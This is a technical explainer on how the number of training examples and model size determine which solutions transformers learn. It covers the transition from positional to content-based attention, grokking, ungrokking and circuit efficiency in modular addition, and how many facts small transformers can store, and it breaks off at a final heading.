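The number of training examples (N), like the starting weights and the order of the training data, can favour one algorithm over another. It can determine which of two solutions fits the data better, even when the architecture can implement both.

In positional attention, the weight that position 3 gives to position 7 depends only on those two positions, while in content-based attention it depends only on the tokens at them. The fixed mixing in the counting experiments was purely positional by design. Ordinary attention can work either way if the embeddings encode position.

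### Two solutions to the histogram task

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) began with the histogram task in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, where "semantic" means content-based. They used sequences of 15 tokens from an alphabet of 15. Their one-layer transformer added a learned position embedding to each token's embedding, and had layer normalisation but no residual connection.

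To obtain each solution separately, they reserved half of the embedding dimensions for letters and half for positions. They then fixed some attention weights at zero, so that attention could respond to only one half, and trained the rest of the model on 35,000 sequences. On 15,000 new sequences, the positional models averaged 99.89% accuracy over ten runs and the content-based models 99.90%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Always giving the same answer would score about 38%.

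In the content-based solution, attention is stronger between identical letters, and relation-based counting relies on this comparison. In the positional solution, the attention pattern is almost the same for every sequence. Each position attends more to itself and roughly evenly to the others, and the feed-forward layer does the counting. The extra weight probably marks the letter to be counted, which a residual connection would do if the model had one.

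Cui and colleagues then lifted the restriction, added a little noise to all the weights and trained for another 100 rounds. The weights moved a distance of about 0.5, compared with about 160 in the original training, and the attention patterns stayed the same. In a later talk, Behrens said the gradient at both solutions was almost zero, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss (the error that training minimises). This doesn't quite show that the solutions are true minima, because training also moves slowly across any nearly flat region. The experiment shows that both solutions exist, but not which one an unrestricted model would learn.

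### A model simple enough to solve

To calculate how the better solution depends on N, Cui and colleagues needed a simpler model, so they removed the feed-forward layer and the alphabet. Each token is instead a new vector of d random numbers, which means there are no recurring tokens to store. In their main example, each input has two tokens, and the task is to mix them in the same proportions as a given target network does.

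The target network has a fixed random vector, q*. It takes the dot product of each token with q* and divides by √d, which gives one number per token. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of their numbers, and softmax turns the scores into content-based weights. The target then blends these with a fixed table of weights that ignores the tokens:

```
target weights = (1 − ω) × content-based weights + ω × fixed weights
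```

The mixing parameter ω sets how positional the task is. At ω = 0 the weights depend only on content, and at ω = 1 only on position. The main example uses ω = 0.3 and a table that gives 0.6 to a token's own position and 0.4 to the other. If the two tokens' numbers are 1 and −0.5, the first token has a score of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other token, and the weights are:

| | Own position | Other position |
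|---|---|---|
| First token, content-based | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| First token, target | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second token, content-based | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Second token, target | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The network being trained, called the student, has a single trainable vector q with d entries. It uses q for both sides of the comparison in place of the usual query and key matrices, so the query and key weights are tied and have rank one. The student adds a positional encoding to each token instead of using a fixed table. This encoding is a fixed vector u for the first position and −u for the second.

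The student can use u to imitate the table. If q points along u, the encodings contribute c at the first position and −c at the second. Each position then has a score of c² with itself and −c² with the other, whatever the tokens are. With c = 0.45, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If q points along q* instead, the student reproduces the target's content-based weights. With only one vector, the student can only approximate the blend.

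Two numbers show which solution a trained student has found:

```
positional overlap:   m = (q · u) / √d
content overlap:      θ = (q · q*) / d
```

The divisors differ because q* gets longer as d grows and u does not. Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an overlap well away from zero means q has gained a component along that direction. The positional solution has m > 0 and θ = 0, and the content-based solution has m = 0 and θ > 0.

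Cui and colleagues analysed the limit in which N and d grow to infinity at a fixed ratio α = N/d, the number of examples per dimension. In this limit, chance differences between training sets average out, and a small set of equations gives the overlaps, training loss and test error of each solution. The derivation relies on one assumption that they expect can be proved but did not prove. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the equations.

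### The transition

For a wide range of ω, the positional solution has the lower training loss until α reaches a threshold, above which the content-based solution does. Both solutions can exist on either side of the threshold. When α crosses it, the overlap m of the solution with the lower loss drops abruptly to zero and the overlap θ jumps up from zero, which physicists call a phase transition. Cui and colleagues found no other solution with a lower training loss, though they did not rule one out.

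In the example with ω = 0.3, the test error of the better solution falls noticeably once the content-based solution becomes the better one. Cui and colleagues plot the threshold, which generally rises with ω because a weaker content-based part takes more examples to detect.

The positional solution probably needs fewer examples because u is the same in every input, so the student mainly has to learn how large a component to place along it. The vector q* has d unknown entries that the student can only infer from the examples, so the number of examples per dimension matters.

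The pattern does not depend on the details of the setup. Simulations showed a similar transition with a different fixed table, with correlated tokens, and with separate vectors for the two sides of the comparison, though the last two changes raised the number of examples needed. Adding a trainable matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging made little difference.

### Comparison with a purely positional model

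Cui and colleagues also trained a linear model that can only use positions. It mixes the two tokens with a 2 × 2 table of trainable weights, which are the same for every input. With so few weights and so many examples, it learns the average of the target's weights. In the example, the averages are about 0.57 for a token's own position and 0.43 for the other.

Below the threshold, the linear model has a lower test error than the student. The student's positional solution is only partly positional, because q also multiplies the tokens themselves, which makes the attention weights vary with content in ways unrelated to the target. The student also has 1,000 trainable parameters in the simulations, compared with four in the linear model, so it can fit more of the chance features of its training set.

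With enough examples, the student does better than the linear model. In every setting that Cui and colleagues tried, this took at least as many examples as the transition did. There can therefore be a range in which the content-based solution already fits the training data better than the positional one, but the linear model, with its fixed mixture, still does better on new inputs.

The positional solution is an approximation that needs little data, not memorisation of examples. It applies roughly the same weights to every input, including new ones, and captures the part of the target that doesn't depend on the tokens. In the linear model, it cannot be memorisation, because four numbers cannot store thousands of examples. The threshold resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition, but there the general solution replaces memorised examples rather than an approximation.

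### Whether training finds the better solution

The theory compares the two solutions but doesn't predict which one training will reach. In the main simulations, gradient descent started at u to reach the positional solution and at q* to reach the content-based one, though starting at q* requires knowing the answer in advance.

Cui and colleagues also trained from random starting points, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and two examples per dimension. At d = 100, some of the 140 runs reached the positional solution and others the content-based one. At larger d, fewer runs reached the content-based solution than the positional one, and many reached neither.

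In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analysed training from a random start with each example used only once. The supply of examples is then unlimited, so a shortage of data cannot be the reason training favours the positional solution. Their target is a similar blend, but the student has to output the attention weights, and the student's vector has a fixed length.

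A random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to both u and the target's vector. The loss is almost flat there, and leaving this region takes most of the training, on the order of d × log d steps. The student then moves quickly to one of the minima. In most cases, the direction in which the loss falls fastest near the start determines which one, and it does not always lead to the lower minimum. The outcome depends on ω and on how uneven the fixed weights are:

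| Minima that exist | Minimum with the lower loss | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Positional only | Positional | Positional |
| Both | Positional | Positional |
| Both | Content-based | Positional |
| Both | Content-based | Content-based |
| Content-based only | Content-based | Content-based |

Training can therefore end at the positional minimum when the content-based one is better, but the opposite error does not appear in these cases. For the most uneven fixed weights that Arnaboldi and colleagues considered (0.88 for a token's own position and 0.12 for the other), the theory predicts that training switches from the content-based to the positional minimum at ω ≈ 0.64. They ran 64 simulations for each value of ω with d = 1,000, and the share that reached the content-based minimum changed at about the predicted point. The change was gradual at this value of d and became sharper at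 larger values.

Positional encodings can also speed up the slow first phase. In one example, the loss near the start is so flat without encodings that the number of steps needed grows as d³, compared with d × log² d with them. But the encodings also create a new local minimum, and training may end there instead of at the best solution.

These results show that, with unlimited fresh examples, training on more data does not guarantee that the student finds the better solution. They do not cover repeated training on a fixed set of examples, which is the setting of the original transition.

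### Several layers and realistic data

The original theory covers a single layer. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several attention layers but leaves out positional encodings, so it can't show whether the transition from attention by position to attention by content also occurs in deeper models. It does show that the number of examples can determine which parts of a deeper network are learnable.

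Researchers asked how many examples an algorithm needs to recover the weights of a two-layer target network at all, if it knows everything about the network except those weights. The algorithm they used appears to be the best possible for this problem.

| Examples per dimension | What the algorithm can learn |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.14 | Neither layer |
| About 0.14 to 0.79 | The second layer only |
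| Above about 0.79 | Both layers |

For d = 1,000, these thresholds correspond to about 140 and 790 examples. With three layers, the last layer again needed the fewest examples to become learnable, and the other two became learnable at about the same number of examples. Ordinary gradient descent on the two-layer task learned the layers in the same order during training, and began to learn the first only when it had learned the second almost perfectly.

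This order did not hold on real data. When Troiani and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers to classify questions by what they ask about, the first layer settled before the second. They did not determine why. The two tasks differ in several ways. For example, real questions contain related words, and the classifier had an additional output layer.

Apart from this experiment, both follow-ups used independent random tokens, as the original solvable model did. Neither tested whether more examples move a model from positional to content-based attention on real text. In the August 2025 talk, Behrens still listed more structured inputs and real tasks among the open questions.

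## Modular addition: how training set size decides between table and rule

In modular addition, the size of the training set decides between a general rule and example memorisation.

Most of the experiments below use the modulus M = 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to train on some and test on all the others.

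### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on small tables of this kind. They were the first to report grokking, in runs where test accuracy eventually rose from chance to 100%. They also found that models with smaller training sets needed more training before they generalised.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer with d = 128, p = 512 and four attention heads. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy took about 10,000 epochs to get close.

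Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay, the models memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also worked in its place, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the model computes once it generalises. The model represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. A full turn brings the angle back to the start, just as the sum returns to 0 at M. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later named this algorithm the Clock.

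For M = 7, each step round the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. To compute 3 + 6, the model needs the angles of 3 and 6, which are 154.3 and 308.6 degrees. It doesn't store the angles themselves. The embedding of each number contains the cosine and sine of its angle, and two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y
           = (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78)  =  −0.22

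sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y
           = (0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78)  =   0.97
```

These values belong to 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2, and 3 + 6 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2.

The products are difficult to compute because a neuron in the feed-forward layer only adds up its inputs. Attention can multiply, since it scales each embedding by a weight that depends on the tokens. Two of the four heads use this to form approximate products, and the outputs of most neurons also behave like such products.

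The model scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum, x + y, and the angle of c, z. A third identity expands this cosine to cos(x + y) × cos z + sin(x + y) × sin z. The values of cos z and sin z are fixed for each answer, so the last set of weights can store them. The cosine is highest when the difference is zero, which happens only at the right answer.

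The model also uses several frequencies, meaning that the numbers go round the circle a different number of times. With M = 7, one turn and two turns give these scores for 3 + 6:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two turns | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

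The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With M = 113, a single frequency leaves much smaller gaps. At 14 turns, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At 35 turns, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie.

The main model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns. Four other runs of the same setup used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by altering the model's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the model clearly worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%.

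This rule also requires storage. The weights hold sines and cosines for all 113 numbers, so the model stores the alphabet, as in inventory-based counting, but not the pairs of numbers.

### The circuit grows before test accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the addition circuit, the mechanism inside the network that performs addition, through training. For one measure, they removed the five frequencies from the scores and recorded the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should do little harm to a model that relies on memorised examples, because there is no reason for a table of examples to be concentrated in five of the 56 possible frequencies. For the other measure, they kept only those five.

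| Epochs | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss falls, even with the five frequencies removed |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Removing the five frequencies does more and more harm, while test loss stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | The weights shrink sharply and test loss drops |

The model therefore learns most of the rule gradually, before test accuracy suddenly rises. During circuit formation, the memorised part still adds misleading scores on unseen pairs. Keeping only the five frequencies removes much of this interference, so the model does better than in the ordinary test.

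Both measures use frequencies that are known only after training, so they explain a run in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a model would generalise.

### Less data, longer delay

How long the delay lasts, and whether there is one, depends on how many pairs the model trains on. For M = 113, Nanda and colleagues found:

| Share of all pairs | Training set size (N) | Result |
|---|---|---|
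| 10% and 20% | 1,280 and 2,550 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | 3,830 to 6,380 | Grokking, later with less data |
| 60% or more | 7,660 or more | Generalisation without a delay |

Changing the modulus also changes N. At M = 53, 30% of the pairs is 843, and the models never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. At M = 401, 30% is about 48,000 pairs, and the models generalised immediately.

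Nanda and colleagues suggested that this pattern arises because a memorised solution becomes more complex with every training example, while the rule does not. Above some training set size, the rule must therefore be the simpler of the two.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with measurable quantities. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

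```
loss  =  error on the training pairs  +  α × (parameter norm)² / 2
```

The parameter norm is the length of the vector that contains all the weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. Even at 100% training accuracy, the first term still falls when the right answer's score rises above the others, because softmax then gives that answer a probability closer to 1. Raising the scores generally takes larger weights, which increases the second term.

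A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores (logits) it produces for a given parameter norm. If a table of examples and a rule both get every training pair right, but the rule needs a smaller norm to produce the same scores, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, which also raises test accuracy.

On this account, grokking has three ingredients: the rule generalises and the table doesn't, the rule is more efficient, and training learns the table faster. Varma and colleagues checked that these are sufficient in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how strongly each one contributed to the scores. One table gave the correct answer for every input, while the other gave correct answers for the training inputs and wrong answers with high confidence for the rest.

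When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell after the usual delay. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables grew at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it has the difference in efficiency built in, and a real network would have to produce that difference by itself.

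A network that has learned the rule already answers every new training pair correctly, so its weights can stay as they are when a pair is added. A table gets nearly every new pair wrong and needs extra weight norm to fit it, so it becomes less efficient as the training set size N grows, while the rule does not. With only a handful of pairs, the table should need less norm than the rule. The two are equally efficient at some size in between, called the critical dataset size.

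### Measuring the two efficiencies

To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the circuits. They trained networks on random labels to get the table. To get the rule, they trained on large shares of the real data and kept the networks whose scores came almost entirely from the periodic patterns. They varied weight decay to get networks with different norms.

As the training set size N increased, networks trained on random labels needed a larger norm to reach the same score, while the norm needed by networks that used the rule didn't change. Some of the memorising networks were more efficient than any that used the rule, which must be true for there to be a crossing point. Results varied a lot between runs with different starting weights, possibly because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

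Random labels may exaggerate how hard it is to memorise real sums, though, because a table that ignores order can store 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 as one entry with real sums but not with random labels. The trend with N should still hold, but the exact crossing point might change.

### Ungrokking

If the table is more efficient than the rule below the critical size, a model that has learned the rule should lose it when training continues on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They trained models on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs.

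On the smallest subsets, training accuracy stayed at 100% while accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The models had earlier answered those pairs correctly, and nothing in the new training data contradicted the rule. This distinguishes ungrokking from ordinary forgetting, where new material usually displaces the old. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply once the subset size fell below roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs. Models also ungrokked on many of the nine other tasks that Varma and colleagues tried.

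Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account, because an explanation based only on how hard the rule is to find would not predict that a model could learn the rule and then lose it with further training.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a model might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 models from random starting weights, ten at each of 20 training set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking, a delayed rise to an intermediate test accuracy. Test accuracy reached 83% in the example they show.

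Many other runs stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One model trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also suspect that many of the semi-grokked models would have generalised fully with more time, so 83% may not be a stable end point.

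Judging by these runs, Nanda and colleagues' models trained on 20% of the data probably failed because 40,000 epochs was too short, not because the table was the better solution. Those models had 2,550 pairs, more than any model in this experiment, and a nearly identical architecture.

The experiments also give different critical sizes. Models that started with the rule had about 70% test accuracy at 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights ended at that level with about 2,000 pairs. In related ungrokking runs, models that started with the rule always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Good solutions therefore exist at these sizes, but training from scratch doesn't find them. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept".

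Later papers use the idea of a critical dataset size more loosely. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) attributes semi-grokking to training below the threshold, although the 200 runs used sizes slightly above Varma and colleagues' estimate of that threshold. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures a threshold in how much of the data a 12,000-parameter model must see, and treats the critical dataset size as the mechanism behind this threshold.

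### Does weight decay move the threshold?

Changing α changes the penalty on norm equally for both circuits, so it shouldn't affect which one has the smaller penalty. The efficiency account therefore predicts that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking but doesn't change the critical size. In the ungrokking experiments, changing the weight decay barely moved the curves of test accuracy against N for modular addition and most of the other tasks, which is consistent with an unchanged critical size.

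The models with M = 53 seem to contradict this, since they generalised only when weight decay rose from 1 to 5. Nanda and colleagues' explanation was that when the table is small, training favours the rule only under stronger weight decay, which differs from the efficiency account. However, those models started from random weights and had limited training time, so a weight decay of 1 may have acted too slowly. The ungrokking models started with the rule, so training could only preserve or remove it.

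More data also solved the problem at M = 53. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of the same width, trained on half the pairs (about 1,400) with a weight decay of 1, generalised after an average of 2,336 steps.

The critical size depends on the modulus. At M = 401, Nanda and colleagues' models failed to generalise from about 16,000 pairs, more than the entire table contains for M = 113. The efficiency account can explain this if the rule needs a larger weight norm as the modulus grows, which is plausible because it has to place more numbers on the circle. In Truong and colleagues' runs, the squared norm after generalisation rose from 188 at M = 53 to 428 at M = 127.

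### What sets the length of the delay

The efficiency account predicts which solution should win but gives no formula for how long that takes. Two studies from 2026 measured the delay at M = 97 for different strengths of weight decay. Manir and Rupa, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained transformers with d = 512 on 20% of the pairs, while Truong and colleagues used d = 128 and 50%.

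| Weight decay | Manir and Rupa: steps from memorising to generalising | Truong and colleagues: total steps to generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None of 3 runs within 400,000 | None of 10 runs within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 202,667 | 12,700 |
| 0.5 | 35,333 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 65,333 | 43,667 (3 of 10 runs) |
| 5 | 24,000 | None of 10 runs |

Both groups found that very weak weight decay makes the delay too long to observe, which fits the efficiency account. They disagree about strong weight decay. Manir and Rupa call 5 the best value for their transformers, but when they trained five models at a weight decay of 1 and five at 5, the average delay was 50,800 steps in both cases. Truong and colleagues' models failed completely at 5. The cause is unclear because the studies differ in width, data and batch size. The narrower width can't be the whole reason, since Nanda and colleagues'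 models with d = 128 did generalise at 5.

Manir and Rupa also compared transformers with plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention. With weight decay tuned separately for each, the transformers took 1.9 times as long, but their delays varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. A few frequencies dominated the final embeddings in both kinds of network. Wider four-layer feed-forward networks with lighter weight decay generalised in all five of Manir and Rupa's own runs, which contradicts their claim that four-layer feed-forward networks fail to grok.

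Truong and colleagues propose a formula for the delay. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed percentage per step, so the time needed to get from the large norm of a memorised solution to the smaller norm of the rule depends on the logarithm of the ratio between them:

```
delay  ≈  ln(squared norm after memorising / squared norm after generalising)
          / (shrinkage per step)
```

At M = 97, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307, a factor of 14. Weight decay alone shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step in this setup, and so shrinks the squared norm by 0.2%. At that rate, the fall would take about 1,320 steps (ln 14 / 0.002). The measured delay averaged 950 steps.

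Across seven moduli, the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. But from M = 53 to M = 127, the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by a factor of 1.7, so the norm ratio explains only part of the change. The norm fell by about 0.14% per step, more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. Truong and colleagues consider this faster than expected because they compare it with the 0.1% for individual weights. The slower fall makes sense if the training error counteracts the shrinkage until the rule is strong enough to take over.

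They also argue that grokking can occur only if the norm is larger after memorising than after generalising. But at a weight decay of 2, their norms averaged 599 after memorising and 602 after generalising, and three of the ten models still generalised after a long delay.

In both this theory and the efficiency account, weight decay drives the change and the rule needs less norm. They differ on what memorising more pairs should do. According to the efficiency account, a larger table needs more norm to produce the same scores. Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm after memorising fell from 5,366 to 3,207 as the modulus rose and the training set grew from about 1,400 to 8,060 pairs. However, they measured these norms when training accuracy passed 99%, not at equal scores. Models with larger moduli reached that point later, so weight decay had more time to act, and the rule may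 already have been partly in place. Every run used half of all pairs, so the experiments can't show whether there is a critical training set size for a given modulus.

### Is a smaller norm the cause?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already explained grokking in terms of the weight norm. Networks with large weights can fit the training data, but in their account only networks with an intermediate norm do well on test data. The delay is then the time training takes to shrink the weights into that range. By changing the norm, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

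Manir and Rupa's measurements seem to support this. In five networks of width 512, the typical weight was between 0.016 and 0.025 when the network generalised, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. But there was only one run per setting, and the efficiency account also predicts a small norm at that point, because the network has just replaced a circuit that needs large weights with one that needs smaller weights. Ungrokking is harder to explain by norm alone, since those models started with a solution that generalised and then lost it.

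Varma and colleagues consider *Omnigrok* compatible with their theory. They think large starting weights can make the general solution slow to learn, but expect the slowness in modular addition to have another cause. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why other researchers have seen grokking without any weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, but didn't test this.

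Properties of the training data other than its size may also matter. *Grokking Explained* (2025) attributes grokking to differences between the training and test distributions. In its experiments on other tasks, the delay in generalisation was more pronounced with smaller samples, but the delay also appeared with 4,000 or 5,000 examples when the two distributions differed enough. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that most demonstrations of grokking use small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

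### Where the periodic features come from

Comparing two circuits' efficiency doesn't explain how training builds the more efficient one. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the periodic patterns from the training data. The answer is always the second number shifted by the first, wrapping round at M. A wave that repeats a whole number of times over the M numbers keeps its shape under every such shift, and only its starting point moves.

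Wang and colleagues showed that in a simple network without attention, these shifts dominate the gradient while the weights are small. Each frequency in each neuron then grows almost independently of the others. A frequency grows faster as it gets larger, so the one with the most favourable starting weights soon dominates the neuron. If no frequency grows fast enough, weight decay shrinks the neuron towards zero.

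In a test on a full addition table with M = 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those, that frequency matched the one the simplified equations predicted. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, the same analysis predicts a different set of patterns, and the trained weights developed those patterns.

In this analysis, the strength of weight decay affects which neurons survive, whereas in the efficiency account it doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The two claims are compatible because the first is about how the rule is built from random weights, and the second is about which solution has the lower loss once both exist. Wang and colleagues' main experiments trained on 80% of the pairs, with some labels randomised, so they don't explain the long delay on small training sets. Even with that much data, a network without weight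 decay memorised the training set and got almost every test pair wrong.

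## Model size: how much a transformer can store, and how fast

Memorised examples take up space in the weights, so a model's size should affect whether it can memorise its training set. The experiments on modular addition mostly varied the number of examples, but other researchers have varied the size of the model to measure how much it can store and how quickly.

### The smallest model that can store N facts

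Basareh and colleagues shrank a model until it could no longer store a set of random facts. Each fact was a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, like (Paris, capital of, France) but with arbitrary symbols. The model received the subject and the relation and had to output the object. There were three relations, and for each subject and relation they drew the object at random from all the entities. The number of facts (N) was therefore 45 with 15 entities and 49,920 with 16,640.

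Their model had one layer, one attention head and a feed-forward width p of four times d. For each of 11 dataset sizes, they separately tuned the learning rate, weight decay and other training settings, and searched for the smallest d at which the model learned every fact.

The smallest d, averaged over three seeds, rose from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. Of the curves they tried, only one fitted to within the variation between seeds:

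```
d  ≈  2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09
```

For large N, doubling the number of facts therefore adds about 1.9 dimensions. Results up to 6,240 facts fitted both a logarithm and a power law, so the evidence for a logarithm comes from the largest datasets.

The result depended heavily on tuning. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the smallest d grew roughly as N^0.75.

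Adding layers had a weaker effect. With d fixed at 8, a one-layer model could store about 730 facts, a four-layer model 2,560 and a sixteen-layer model 4,850. The deeper models used more of the training budget before they succeeded, so longer training might let them store more.

Some datasets contained regularities. In one kind, every relation was symmetric, so if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A. In another, the third relation followed from the first two, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". From 360 facts upwards, both kinds needed fewer dimensions than random facts. With the limited tuning, this difference disappeared, so a model may fail to use a regularity just because of its training settings. The smaller d doesn't show how the model uses the regularity, which for symmetric facts could be by storing each pair once, like the addition table that ignores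 order.

### Counting the embedding table

Despite the logarithm, storing many more facts still takes a much larger model, because d is only the length of each row in the embedding table, and the table needs a row for every entity. In these datasets, every three new facts add a row. Basareh and colleagues leave the table out of their main parameter count, as is common.

For the largest dataset, the table has 16,643 rows, one for each entity and relation:

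```
embedding table:      16,643 × 19           =  316,217
rest of the model:    12 × 19² + 15 × 19    =    4,617
model size:                                    320,834
```

Picking out one of 16,640 objects takes log₂(16,640) = 14.02 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. This is 2.18 bits per parameter across the whole model. Storing all the facts in the parameters outside the table would take 152 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the facts must be in the table.

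| Facts (N) | Smallest d | Embedding table | Rest of the model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 60 | 180 | 0.72 |
| 360 | 6.7 | 820 | 630 | 1.71 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 5,400 | 1,440 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 29,800 | 2,680 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 316,200 | 4,620 | 2.18 |

As the number of facts grows 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, the model size grows 47-fold. The model size grows faster because each object takes more bits to specify when there are more entities. Basareh and colleagues' own figures for bits per parameter level off, which makes it hard to accept their suggestion that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate.

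In the largest dataset, each entity's row has to hold three answers, or 42 bits, in 19 numbers, which is about two bits per number. If that rate is constant, it follows almost directly that d has to grow with the logarithm of the number of entities.

A constant number of bits per parameter also largely explains why depth has a weaker effect. At d = 8, each layer has 872 parameters. If every parameter stored two bits, a sixteen-layer model would hold about 5,200 facts, not far from the 4,850 that Basareh and colleagues measured. The number of facts grows more slowly than the number of layers mainly because adding facts also adds entities, so each fact takes more bits.

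In a further experiment they kept N at 9,216 and replaced entities with relations, which shrinks the table:

| Entities | Relations | Smallest d | Embedding table | Rest of the model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 55,300 | 520 | 2.17 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 47,100 | 3,050 | 2.13 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 22,500 | 17,900 | 2.09 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 8,640 | 24,980 | 1.81 |

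The number of facts is the same in every row, but the smallest d ranges from 6 to 45. When the table has few rows, the other weights have to store more, which requires a larger d. The storage rate varies much less than d does, so d alone is a poor measure of how much a model can store.

### How embeddings hold facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how a model can store facts in its embeddings. In their task, each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different attribute.

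In their construction, a subject's embedding has one block for each relation, such as birthplace or job, and each block contains a code for the subject's attribute for that relation. Ten entries, each 1 or −1, can form 1,024 codes, so doubling the number of attributes takes only one more entry per block. The feed-forward layer detects the relation in the question and lets only the matching block through. It doesn't need to store any facts, and the same few neurons work for every subject.

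This is still example memorisation, because each fact is a separate training example. The answers here are stored in the embedding table, whereas inventory-based counting stores its list of tokens in the feed-forward layer.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training finds such a solution. They used eight relations, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. They fixed the feed-forward width p at 64 in some runs and set it to four times d in others, which separates the effects of d and p.

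| Embeddings | p = 64 | p = 4d |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | d grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects | the same |
| Frozen at random values | d grows roughly in proportion to the number of subjects | d grows roughly with its square root |

Frozen embeddings can't hold facts, so the model must store them elsewhere. The number of weights in the feed-forward layer grows in proportion to d when p is fixed, and in proportion to d² when p is 4d. Storing a constant number of bits per weight would therefore produce the two growth rates for frozen embeddings.

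The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from replacing the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new set of facts and rewrote the subject embeddings to encode them. The old feed-forward layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, which it could not have done if it had stored the original facts.

The errors of models that were too small also fit this explanation. With 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and d between 24 and 48, 78% to 84% of the model's errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this mistake much less often, in about 39% of errors in one comparison.

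### Two bits or 3.6?

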